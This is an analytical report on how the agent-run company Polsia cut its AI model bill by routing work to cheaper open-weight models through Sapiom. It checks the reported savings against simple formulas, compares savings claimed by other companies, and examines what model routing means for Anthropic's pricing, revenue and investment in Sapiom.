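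Albergotti reports that Polsia's projected annual revenue rose from $100,000 to $10 million almost overnight this year, while its spending on Anthropic's models reached $1.2 million a month. Cera hired Sapiom, which ran a series of evaluations. Zerbib says the bill then fell to about $100,000 a month.

Polsia's old bill came to $14.4 million a year, or $1.44 for every dollar of projected revenue, before servers and other costs, so the company could not have kept paying it for long. The new bill is $1.2 million a year, or 12 cents for every dollar of that revenue.

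Other reports support the account of rapid growth. *Polsia* (2026), a Product Hunt launch listing from 24 February, gives annual revenue of more than $450,000. A month later, Garfinkle reported $4.5 million. Chowdhry's *Polsia* reports that by May the figure was approaching $10 million and the company had raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation.

These figures are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year, so they can overstate what a company will earn if customers leave. Cera said in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate* that about half of new customers cancel in the first month, and that some revenue, such as domain name sales, does not recur.

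The Currency's *The rise of million dollar companies with just one employee* reports that Polsia has 10,000 paying customers. At the basic price of $49 a month, they would bring in $5.9 million a year. The rest of the $10 million would have to come from extra tasks, domain names and the 20% of its customers' revenue that Polsia took. The old bill works out to $120 per customer per month, and the new one to $10. This comparison is rough because the customer count and the two bills may come from different months.

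### Cera's account

Cera said in GTMnow's podcast *How He Built a $250M Company With Zero Employees* (29 May 2026) that when he set Polsia's subscription price, each task cost him $1 to $1.50 in model use. He expected to lower that to $1, so one task a night would cost about $30 a month. That would leave $19 of the subscription, most of which would go to hosting.

Costs rose instead. As customers' websites grew, the agents took longer to find and fix bugs and turned to expensive models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus. A single task sometimes cost $20 or $30. Cera said Polsia was breaking even or losing money.

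He then worked with a supplier to rent GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and to run models they chose on them. He said this made the price about 100 times lower. Cera argued that open-weight models had caught up with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and that his customers did not need anything better.

The supplier was probably Sapiom. The name appears as "CPM" in GTMnow's automatic transcript, which also misspells Polsia as "Porsche". Polsia named Sapiom among its technology partners that month, and Sapiom says it runs open-weight models on dedicated GPUs in California.

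If the supplier was Sapiom, much of the saving came more than two months before Router's launch. Sapiom may have tried an early version of Router on Polsia's traffic, but Cera credited the saving to the rented hardware and cheaper models. So his case is better evidence that moving an agent's work to open-weight models saves money than of how much a new customer will save by changing two lines of code.

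Polsia also had help that most customers would not get. Cera said he had commercial agreements with four infrastructure companies, which provided engineers to build what he needed in exchange for the traffic he brought them. The cost of those engineers would not appear in a $100,000 inference bill. It is also unclear whether that bill includes GPU rent. If Polsia pays that rent separately, its total costs fell by less than Zerbib's figures suggest.

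Polsia's bill probably did not stay at $1.2 million a month for long. Cera said he still had about $1 million in the bank when he began raising the larger round. At that rate, with revenue of $10 million a year, Polsia would have spent at least $367,000 a month more than it took in and used up the $1 million in less than three months. Discounts or free credits from Anthropic could have made the money last longer.

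### Three versions of the saving

The public figures on how much Polsia's bill fell all appear to come from Sapiom. Albergotti cites Zerbib for the lower bill and gives no separate source for the old one. The Next Web repeats Semafor's numbers. In its August post, Sapiom gives the same figures for an unnamed customer, almost certainly Polsia.

However, Sapiom claimed a smaller saving in its press release the same day, saying that "one customer" had cut inference costs by 75% after moving its agents to Sapiom. Polsia's bill fell by 92%. A 75% cut would have left it paying $300,000 a month.

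The 75% figure may describe another customer. It could also describe Polsia at an earlier stage, or the cost of each task instead of the whole bill. If each task became 75% cheaper and Polsia ran a third as many tasks, its bill would fall from $1.2 million to $100,000. Sapiom has not given enough detail to choose between these explanations.

According to the August post, before moving to Sapiom, the unnamed customer could not explain what it had bought with $12,000 in one day. That figure is hard to reconcile with the old bill of $1.2 million a month, which averages $40,000 a day, more than three times as much.

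The $12,000 figure may date from an earlier month. If Polsia's costs grew in proportion to its revenue, it would have been spending $12,000 a day when its run rate was about $3 million, a level it passed between late February and late March. The day could also have been unusually quiet, or the team's total could have covered only some of its agents.

Polsia may also be the customer that ran 34,000 agents every day. If so, its old bill would be $1.18 per agent per day, close to what Cera said a task cost, and its new bill would be about 10 cents. This fits the larger figures reasonably well, but Sapiom has not said that they are the same customer.

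Albergotti writes that Sapiom reduced Polsia's "token-consumption" tenfold, but his figures are in dollars and show a twelvefold fall. Token use may have changed much less, because moving work to a cheaper model lowers the price per token without necessarily reducing the number used.

### How much cheaper the replacement must be

A simple formula shows what a saving of this size requires. Let f be the share of spending that moves to a cheaper model. Let r be the price ratio, which is the cheaper model's cost for a piece of work divided by the frontier model's cost for the same work. As a fraction of the old bill, the new one is:

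remaining bill = (1 − f) + fr

The first term is the cost of the work that stays on the frontier model, and the second is the cost of the work that moves to the cheaper model. The customer would still pay the first term even if the cheaper model were free. The table shows how many times cheaper that model must be to produce each of the two savings Sapiom claims.

| Share of spending that moves | For a 75% cut | For a twelvefold cut |
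|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 times cheaper | 12 times cheaper |
| 99% | 4.1 times | 13.5 times |
| 95% | 4.8 times | 28 times |
| 93% | 5.2 times | 70 times |
| 90% | 6 times | Impossible |
| 80% | 16 times | Impossible |

The 75% claim is easy to believe on these numbers. A business could keep a tenth of its spending on a frontier model, move the rest to a model that costs one-sixth as much, and save 75%. The twelvefold cut is much harder to achieve, because if 10% of spending stays on the frontier model, the bill cannot fall below $120,000.

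Zerbib said an expensive frontier model makes no sense "in 95% of cases." If Polsia moved 95% of its spending to a cheaper model, that model would have to cost about 1/28 as much to account for the savings. This is possible at current prices. In the 50-step example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about 1/33 as much as Claude Fable 5.2, provided it takes the same steps. If extra steps doubled DeepSeek's cost, the $1.2 million bill would fall to about $129,000.

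The gap was smaller in the *Claw-Eval* tests described earlier, where DeepSeek V3.2 cost a ninth as much per run as Claude Opus 4.6. Moving 95% of spending to the cheaper model at that ratio would save 84% and leave a bill of about $187,000.

Zerbib's 95% is also a share of cases, while f is a share of spending, and hard tasks usually cost more than easy ones. If the hardest 5% of tasks each cost twice as much as the others, they account for 9.5% of spending, and leaving them on the frontier model rules out a twelvefold cut.

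Polsia's costs were probably more uneven than that. If one task in 20 cost $20 and the rest cost $1.50, the expensive tasks would make up 41% of the bill. To reach $100,000, Polsia would have had to move most of those tasks to a cheaper model too, or make them much shorter.

Cera's estimate that the new models are 100 times cheaper is consistent with the monthly total of about $100,000 if Polsia moved about 93% of its spending to them. The moved work would then cost about $11,000 a month, and the other $89,000 would still go to frontier models. But Cera gave the figure loosely in conversation and did not say whether he meant the price of a token or the cost of a finished task.

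Switching models may not account for all of the savings. If Polsia first halved its bill by making better use of prompt caching, trimming the context and stopping agents from repeating failed steps, switching would only have to cut the remaining bill sixfold. With 95% of spending moved to it, a model about eight times cheaper would be enough.

Caching can save more where a developer has neglected it. It would cut the cost of the 50-step run by about 82% at the cache-read price of Anthropic's older models. A customer that had never used caching could reduce a $1.2 million bill to roughly $212,000 without changing models. Retries are another plausible source of savings, because the unnamed customer had no way to track them.

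### Savings at other companies

Several other companies have reported how much they saved with routers or open-weight models. Goldman gives a general range, and Ramp advertises an average for its router. *Liner launches AI API to cut model costs by over 50%* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers a router from the AI research company Liner. Gergely's *The Pulse* collects results from Uber, AT&T and Pinterest. The most detailed account is Atomic Object's *How to Move an AI App from a Frontier Model* (2026), in which a developer describes moving a prototype to an open-weight model.

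| Who produced the figure | Saving | Compared with | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed companies, reported by Goldman | Up to 30% | Not stated | Not reported |
| Ramp, which sells a router | 40% on average | Not stated | Not reported |
| Liner, which sells a router | Over 50% | Its own spending in the first half of 2026 | Separate benchmarks run by Liner |
| Uber | 34% per request, 52% per session | Its own earlier costs | No noticeable change in code, according to Gergely |
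| AT&T | Up to 56% on some tasks | Its own earlier costs | 2% lower |
| Pinterest | Over 92% per transaction | Comparable closed models | Better, according to its chief executive |
| Atomic Object | 91.5% per document extraction | Comparable frontier-model calls | 86.7% of accepted topics fully or partly reproduced |

Ramp's figure is the hardest to interpret. The chart on its page is labeled "40% lower", but the chart's data end only 30% below the starting point. Ramp also quotes a customer, Delphi, as saying it cut model costs by 92%. Neither company explains how it measured the saving or whether the answers stayed as good.

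Liner compared its token spending in August with the first half of the year. Its router may have caused the whole drop, but total spending also falls when employees use AI less or suppliers cut prices. Liner did not report how much work it did in each period.

Uber's figures per request and per session avoid some of that problem. Cheaper models seem to account for only part of the saving. If each request cost 34% less and each session 52% less, the average session must have used about 27% fewer requests. Uber moved some work to open-weight models, but it also lowered the default effort setting, shortened context once it passed 400,000 tokens and cached prompts. Its total AI costs have stayed flat since March while use has grown.

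AT&T's costs fell by as much as 56% on some advanced tasks, such as coding, after it began using the router LiteLLM, according to an executive quoted in The Information. Gergely cites the same executive but says AT&T cut its whole AI bill by 56%. AT&T is also one of the few companies to put a number on the loss of quality, and its developers still use frontier models for complex work.

Pinterest and Atomic Object report savings as large as Polsia's, and both moved specific kinds of work to open-weight models. Pinterest trained those models further on its own data, and its cost per transaction is less than 8% of the cost with a comparable closed model. If the ratio were exactly 8%, Polsia would have had to move more than 99% of its spending to the cheaper models to cut its costs twelvefold.

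A developer at Atomic Object wanted to extract and classify information from documents. He collected about four months of past examples, including difficult ones, and decided the correct outputs himself. He then ran each candidate model on the same material, changing one thing at a time. The open-weight model he chose cost about three cents per extraction, which implies about 35 cents for the frontier model.

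However, the cheaper product was different from the old one. The cheaper models did poorly at determining how new information related to information already in the system. He moved this work out of the main process, partly because people had been spending too much time correcting it. The new model also failed to reproduce 13.3% of the topics that people had accepted from the old system, and some of the rest were only partial matches.

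The large savings come mostly from replacing the model for a whole job, while companies that route a mixture of work usually report savings of 30% to 56%. Routers in the research described earlier saved about 32% to 59% when they matched or beat a strong model's accuracy. Gergely also cites Databricks' interviews with engineers at Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp, in which open models produced the biggest savings and routing came second. Polsia's 92% looks much more like the result of replacing a model than of ordinary routing, which agrees with Cera's account.

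### Whether Polsia's agents still do the work as well

Sapiom has not published the results of its evaluations for Polsia, so outsiders cannot tell which tasks it tested, how it scored the answers or how far quality could fall before it rejected a model. Cera argued that his customers do not need the best models, but that does not establish that their websites work as well as before.

Much of Polsia's work is coding, where the choice of open-weight model can greatly affect how many tasks get solved. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the research institute imec, tested a range of models on 64 real coding tasks. A frontier model solved 40 of them, while a smaller model that fits on one GPU solved about 21. The largest open-weight model matched the frontier model, but it needed a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. If Polsia's saving came from using a model like the smaller one,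 it may have come with a drop in solved tasks that the largest model would have avoided.

Polsia should have the records to settle this. Its agents handle refunds and turn customers' complaints into bug reports, so it could compare how often refunds and complaints occurred before and after the change, and how many new customers cancelled in their first month.

The savings per task also depend on how many tasks Polsia ran. If it ran half as many when its bill was $100,000, the cost of each task fell sixfold, and if it ran twice as many, 24-fold. Either is possible at a company that was growing quickly and losing half its new customers within a month. Cera was also considering a free version, which would add tasks without adding much revenue.

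With both kinds of data, Polsia could calculate its cost per completed task. Suppose a task used to cost $1.50 and succeeded 80% of the time, and now costs 12.5 cents and succeeds 50% of the time. The cost per completed task would fall from $1.88 to 25 cents, a saving of 87%, but half of customers' tasks would fail, up from 20%.

Polsia could have come out ahead even with such a decline. With 10,000 customers and $10 million in annual revenue, it earned about $83 a month per customer, while models cost it $120 per customer before the switch. At $10 per customer, it would have $73 left for hosting and other expenses. Even if worse results drove away a quarter of its customers, Polsia would go from losing at least $367,000 a month to having about $550,000 a month left after paying for models.

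## Why Anthropic backs a company that cuts spending on its models

When Anthropic first invested in Sapiom, in February 2026, Sapiom sold a way for agents to pay for services. That suited Anthropic, since an agent that can buy a web search or send a text message gives a business more reason to run Claude. Sapiom already offered access to competing models but did not steer customers towards the cheaper ones. By August it had launched a router that did. Anthropic was still a backer then, even though Polsia, Sapiom's best-known customer, had cut its monthly bill for Anthropic's models from $1.2 million to about $100,000.

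### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has not publicly explained the investment, and neither company has disclosed the size of the stake. Sapiom's August release quotes Zerbib and Dragonfly's Haseeb Qureshi but nobody from Anthropic. It is also unclear how much Anthropic added in August, since the release mentions only its "continued backing". The Next Web took this to mean that Anthropic returned for the Series A, which is the natural reading, but the new investment may have been small.

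Any plausible investment in Sapiom would be minor for Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, which is about $184 million a day. If Anthropic had supplied all $50 million that Sapiom has raised, the investment would have equaled less than seven hours' revenue.

Accel, which led the seed round, lists Anthropic among the "notable strategics" that joined. Strategic investors usually have a business interest in a start-up as well as a financial one, but Accel does not say what Anthropic's business interest was.

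Some of the money could have come through the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures launched in 2024. According to Anthropic, Menlo finances the $100 million fund, so any investment by the fund would be Menlo's money. Anthropic contributes technical guidance and credits for using its models, according to an announcement carried by AIwire (2024). Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented Sapiom in the seed round, lists Menlo and Anthropic as separate investors, which suggests that Anthropic invested directly.

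Menlo Ventures' *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (2025) mentions a new investment in "AI payments infrastructure" during the quarter in which Zerbib founded Sapiom. Menlo does not name the company, so any link to Sapiom is a guess. The same update lists OpenRouter, the best-known router, among the fund's successes, so Anthropic was already associated with a fund that had backed a router. Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation* says founders do not have to build on Claude to get the fund's money.

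### Whether growth could make up for the lost spending

Zerbib says Anthropic and Sapiom want the same thing. He told Albergotti that lower costs will let companies build more agents, and that some of the added work will need the most powerful models. He expects "trillions of agents" within three years.

Polsia's bill gives a way to test this. Suppose 5% of the original $1.2 million in spending stays with Anthropic, in line with Zerbib's 95% figure. Anthropic then earns $60,000 a month. If s is the share of spending that stays and the mix of easy and hard work does not change, the customer's total work has to grow by this factor before Anthropic earns as much as before:

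growth needed = 1 ÷ s

At 5%, the work has to grow twentyfold. The table applies the formula to other shares, assuming the cheaper models cost about 1/28 as much for the same work, as in the earlier estimate for Polsia.

| Share that stays with Anthropic | Monthly bill after the switch | Growth needed | Monthly bill after that growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | 20 times | $2.00 million |
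| 10% | $158,000 | 10 times | $1.58 million |
| 25% | $332,000 | 4 times | $1.33 million |
| 50% | $621,000 | 2 times | $1.24 million |
| 70% | $853,000 | 1.4 times | $1.22 million |

In every row, the customer has to end up spending more than the original $1.2 million, because Anthropic used to receive the whole bill and now shares it with another supplier. Polsia would need a model bill of $2 million a month, which would require $200 million in annual revenue if it kept spending 12 cents on models per dollar of revenue.

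Ordinary routing is much less of a threat. A customer that keeps 70% of its spending with Anthropic needs to do only about 1.4 times as much work to bring that spending back to its original level, which a growing company might do within a few months.

Zerbib's own forecast weakens his argument. He expects the most growth to come from agents that do simple tasks, which need a frontier model least. If only 2% of Polsia's additional work went to Anthropic, measured at the old prices, Polsia's total work would have to grow more than 48-fold for Anthropic to earn as much from it as before.

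Zerbib's case is stronger for the market as a whole. Some businesses could never have afforded to run their agents entirely on frontier models, so anything they spend with Anthropic is new revenue. Nineteen such businesses spending $60,000 a month each would replace what Anthropic lost from Polsia. Whether they appear depends on how many useful agents were previously too expensive to run, which Zerbib doesn't estimate.

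### Other possible reasons

Anthropic may also have had a simpler motive, though any account of its motives is inference. It first invested before Router existed, and early investors often put money into later rounds to keep their share of the company from shrinking. Its decision to invest again in August may have had little to do with its view of routing.

Anthropic could also benefit if a customer with unsustainable costs stays in business. Polsia's old model bill exceeded its revenue. If the company had run out of money after three more months, Anthropic would have collected $3.6 million before the payments stopped. At $60,000 a month, Anthropic would need five years to collect the same amount, or just over 20 months if the payments grew by 10% a month.

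That argument assumes Polsia was close to failure, which is doubtful. Its $30 million funding round could have covered a shortfall of $367,000 a month for almost seven years, with no growth and no other costs. The shortfall would have grown with its customer base, but investors might have paid Polsia's Anthropic bills for some time.

A shortage of computing power gives Anthropic a more immediate reason to tolerate some lost traffic. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. If easy work moves elsewhere, Anthropic can rent less at those prices or use the freed capacity for customers who pay more.

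This advantage may not last, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the amount due in the 12 months after September at $69.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Much of this money is due whether or not customers use the capacity, so Anthropic will need traffic to fill the new data centres once they open.

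Anthropic's stake is too small to work as a hedge, an investment that pays off when the main business suffers. Suppose Anthropic owns 2% of Sapiom and Sapiom sells for $8 billion, the price Stripe reportedly agreed to pay for OpenRouter. Anthropic would receive $160 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter.

Refusing to invest would not have protected Anthropic either. Polsia could have used one of dozens of other routers, or rented chips and run open-weight models. As a shareholder, Anthropic at least gains if Sapiom succeeds, and it may learn which work customers move away from Claude. These benefits and the earlier date of its first investment seem to explain Anthropic's backing better than a belief that Polsia's work will grow twentyfold.

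### How routing could lower frontier prices

Axios made the opposing case in August 2026, arguing that routing makes models interchangeable, which could reduce the profit margins of the companies that make the most advanced ones.

Without a router, a developer who wants to change models has to alter the software and test it again, and may accept a higher price to avoid the trouble. A router removes much of that work, so a competitor's price cut can attract customers almost at once. Under the weighted rule described earlier, a router should pay extra for a better model only up to the value of the additional correct answers:

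highest price premium per call = difference in accuracy × value of a correct answer

If Claude makes the correct refund decision one percentage point more often than a competitor, and each correct decision is worth $1, the store should pay at most one cent more per call for Claude. The same difference in accuracy justifies paying $5 more to read a contract if a correct reading is worth $500. Routing therefore puts the most pressure on prices for easy work, where models perform alike, and for low-value work, where mistakes cost little.

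Investors worried about Anthropic's prices before the routing boom. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Premium Pricing Is at Risk, JPMorgan Analysts Say* (2025) reports that developers were paying about eight times as much for Anthropic's models as for similar products from Google and OpenAI. The analysts doubted Anthropic could keep charging that much.

By June 2026, some customers were making the same point more forcefully. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of the start-up Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". The article argues that Anthropic could suffer more than other developers because it depends heavily on business customers.

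PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the cost of a task depends less on token prices than on how many calls an agent makes and how often it fails. A router that compared the cost of finished work might therefore choose Claude despite its higher token price. It will for some tasks, but in the *Claw-Eval* tests, finished work still cost much less with DeepSeek than with Claude Opus.

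Routers can also bring model makers new business. Matan Grinberg, chief executive of Factory AI, told Axios that routing platforms expose frontier models to more users and more kinds of work. Axios describes Factory as a routing company, so Grinberg has an interest in reassuring the model makers. Still, Sapiom's Router could plausibly do the same. A business that starts with a cheap model might first use Claude when Router sends it a hard task.

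### Losing access to Fable

Many companies had a reason to add a second supplier even if they were satisfied with Anthropic's prices. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Dataiku's Florian Douetteau said these restrictions made customers wary of relying on one provider. He told Goldman that the chief information officer of a Fortune 500 company had described learning late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might be gone by Monday. Douetteau said such companies wanted to be able to switch to another provider or an open-weight model at short notice.

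A company that wants a second model only as a backup may keep sending nearly all its tasks to Claude. But it has to test the second model and connect it to its agents in advance, which is also the main work involved in switching to save money. When Anthropic next raises a price or a competitor cuts one, the company can respond much more easily.

Other customers have left because they distrust a supplier that might compete with them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. Joseph Perla, founder of TrustedRouter, told Axios that some customers come to his company because they dislike "what Anthropic is becoming". Perla is describing his own sales, but Spellbook's move suggests the concern is real. Lower prices would do little to win back such customers.

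### How model makers have responded

Frontier developers have responded most directly by charging less. Axios reports that average token costs fell steeply after mid-May, as they cut prices to win back customers. The table compares older prices from PitchBook and Sacra with the prices of later model versions.

| Model line | Earlier version, per million output tokens | Later version, per million output tokens | Reduction |
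|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | GPT-5.6: $6.00 | GPT-6: $0.50 | 92% |
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6: $30 | GPT-6.2: $10 | 67% |
| Claude Opus | 4.8: $25 | 5.5: $20 | 20% |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $50 | 5.2: $40 | 20% |

The price of Luna, OpenAI's small model, fell by the same percentage as Polsia's bill. Sol, the most expensive OpenAI model on PitchBook's July list, also got cheaper, but OpenAI has since introduced Astra above it, and Astra 6.2 costs $40. OpenAI's best model therefore costs more than it did in July, while its small one costs far less. We would expect this if competition is strongest for easy work, although cheaper ways of running small models could also explain it.

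Anthropic has also reduced what customers pay for a finished task. It stated in its October IPO prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). According to Forkast, Anthropic put the savings from Fable 5.1 at about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on agent tasks. These savings are about as large as those from ordinary routing, and customers can get them without leaving Anthropic. The coding company Cognition moved its Opus 5 traffic to Fable 5.1 on launch day.

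Anthropic can use Claude Haiku 5.5 to compete for the easiest calls, but that will not recover much revenue. Haiku's output price is an eightieth of Fable's, so Anthropic loses almost as much revenue when a customer moves a call from Fable to Haiku as when the customer moves it to DeepSeek.

Another approach is to sign customers to longer contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic increasingly offers businesses lower token prices in return for non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Such a contract reduces the savings from a router. Suppose a company has promised Anthropic at least $500,000 a month and spends $600,000. If it moves half of its work to another provider's model, it uses only $300,000 worth of Anthropic's tokens but still owes $500,000, so it saves $100,000 minus the cost of the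 other model.

These commitments cover a limited part of Anthropic's business. Sacra reports that customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future services at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June. The September total is less than Anthropic's revenue for one quarter.

Model makers also offer a limited form of routing in their own products. Axios reports that they offer model pickers, which let users choose a model or a level of intelligence for each task. These pickers can reduce a customer's bill, but they include only the company's own models.

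Anthropic competes with another part of Sapiom's business. Its Claude Managed Agents service runs agents for eight cents per active hour plus the cost of tokens, according to Sacra, while Sapiom charges up to $1 per run on its Runtime. In February, SiliconANGLE suggested that Anthropic might eventually handle agents' payments for tools. Sapiom therefore has an investor that could copy its most promising sources of profit.

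### Whether businesses are spending less on frontier models

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might have to lower its token prices. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Those customers can use a router to send work to other models without cancelling anything.

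Anthropic's revenue has kept rising so far, growing by 47% between the second and third quarters, down from 144% in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, if customers had used the models just as much.

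Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, including those who cut back or left. This supports Zerbib's view that growth in use can outweigh savings. But most of that year came before the summer's routing boom, and the figure doesn't measure how much more customers would have spent without cheaper alternatives.

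Routing may have contributed to the slowdown, but there are several other explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to OpenAI's strong Astra model, customers' dislike of several Claude Opus releases, and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable users. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. Anthropic's growth was also bound to slow eventually after its revenue more than doubled in a single quarter.

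OpenAI's results do not isolate the effect of routing either. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter. Spending on both companies' models was rising, but OpenAI's much slower growth could equally be due to customers moving to Anthropic or to open-weight models.

OpenRouter's traffic rankings exaggerate the shift because they count tokens instead of dollars. A customer that moves nine-tenths of its tokens from Claude to a model costing a twentieth as much still spends about two-thirds of its model budget on Claude. Sacra also found Claude Opus 5 in ninth place for the week ending 18 August, so Anthropic was not missing from the top ten all month.

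Uber's case shows how frontier developers could lose revenue even as AI use grows. Uber has kept its total AI costs flat partly by moving work to open-weight models. Unless it was spending very little on frontier models to begin with, their developers probably earn less from Uber than they would have without the change, and perhaps less than they did before.

Cases like Polsia's would have to become common before they affected Anthropic's results. If Polsia kept 5% of its old spending with Anthropic, Anthropic lost about $3.4 million a quarter. About 50 customers would have to make the same cut to reduce its third-quarter revenue by 1%. That is roughly one in five of the approximately 250 customers that had each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous year.
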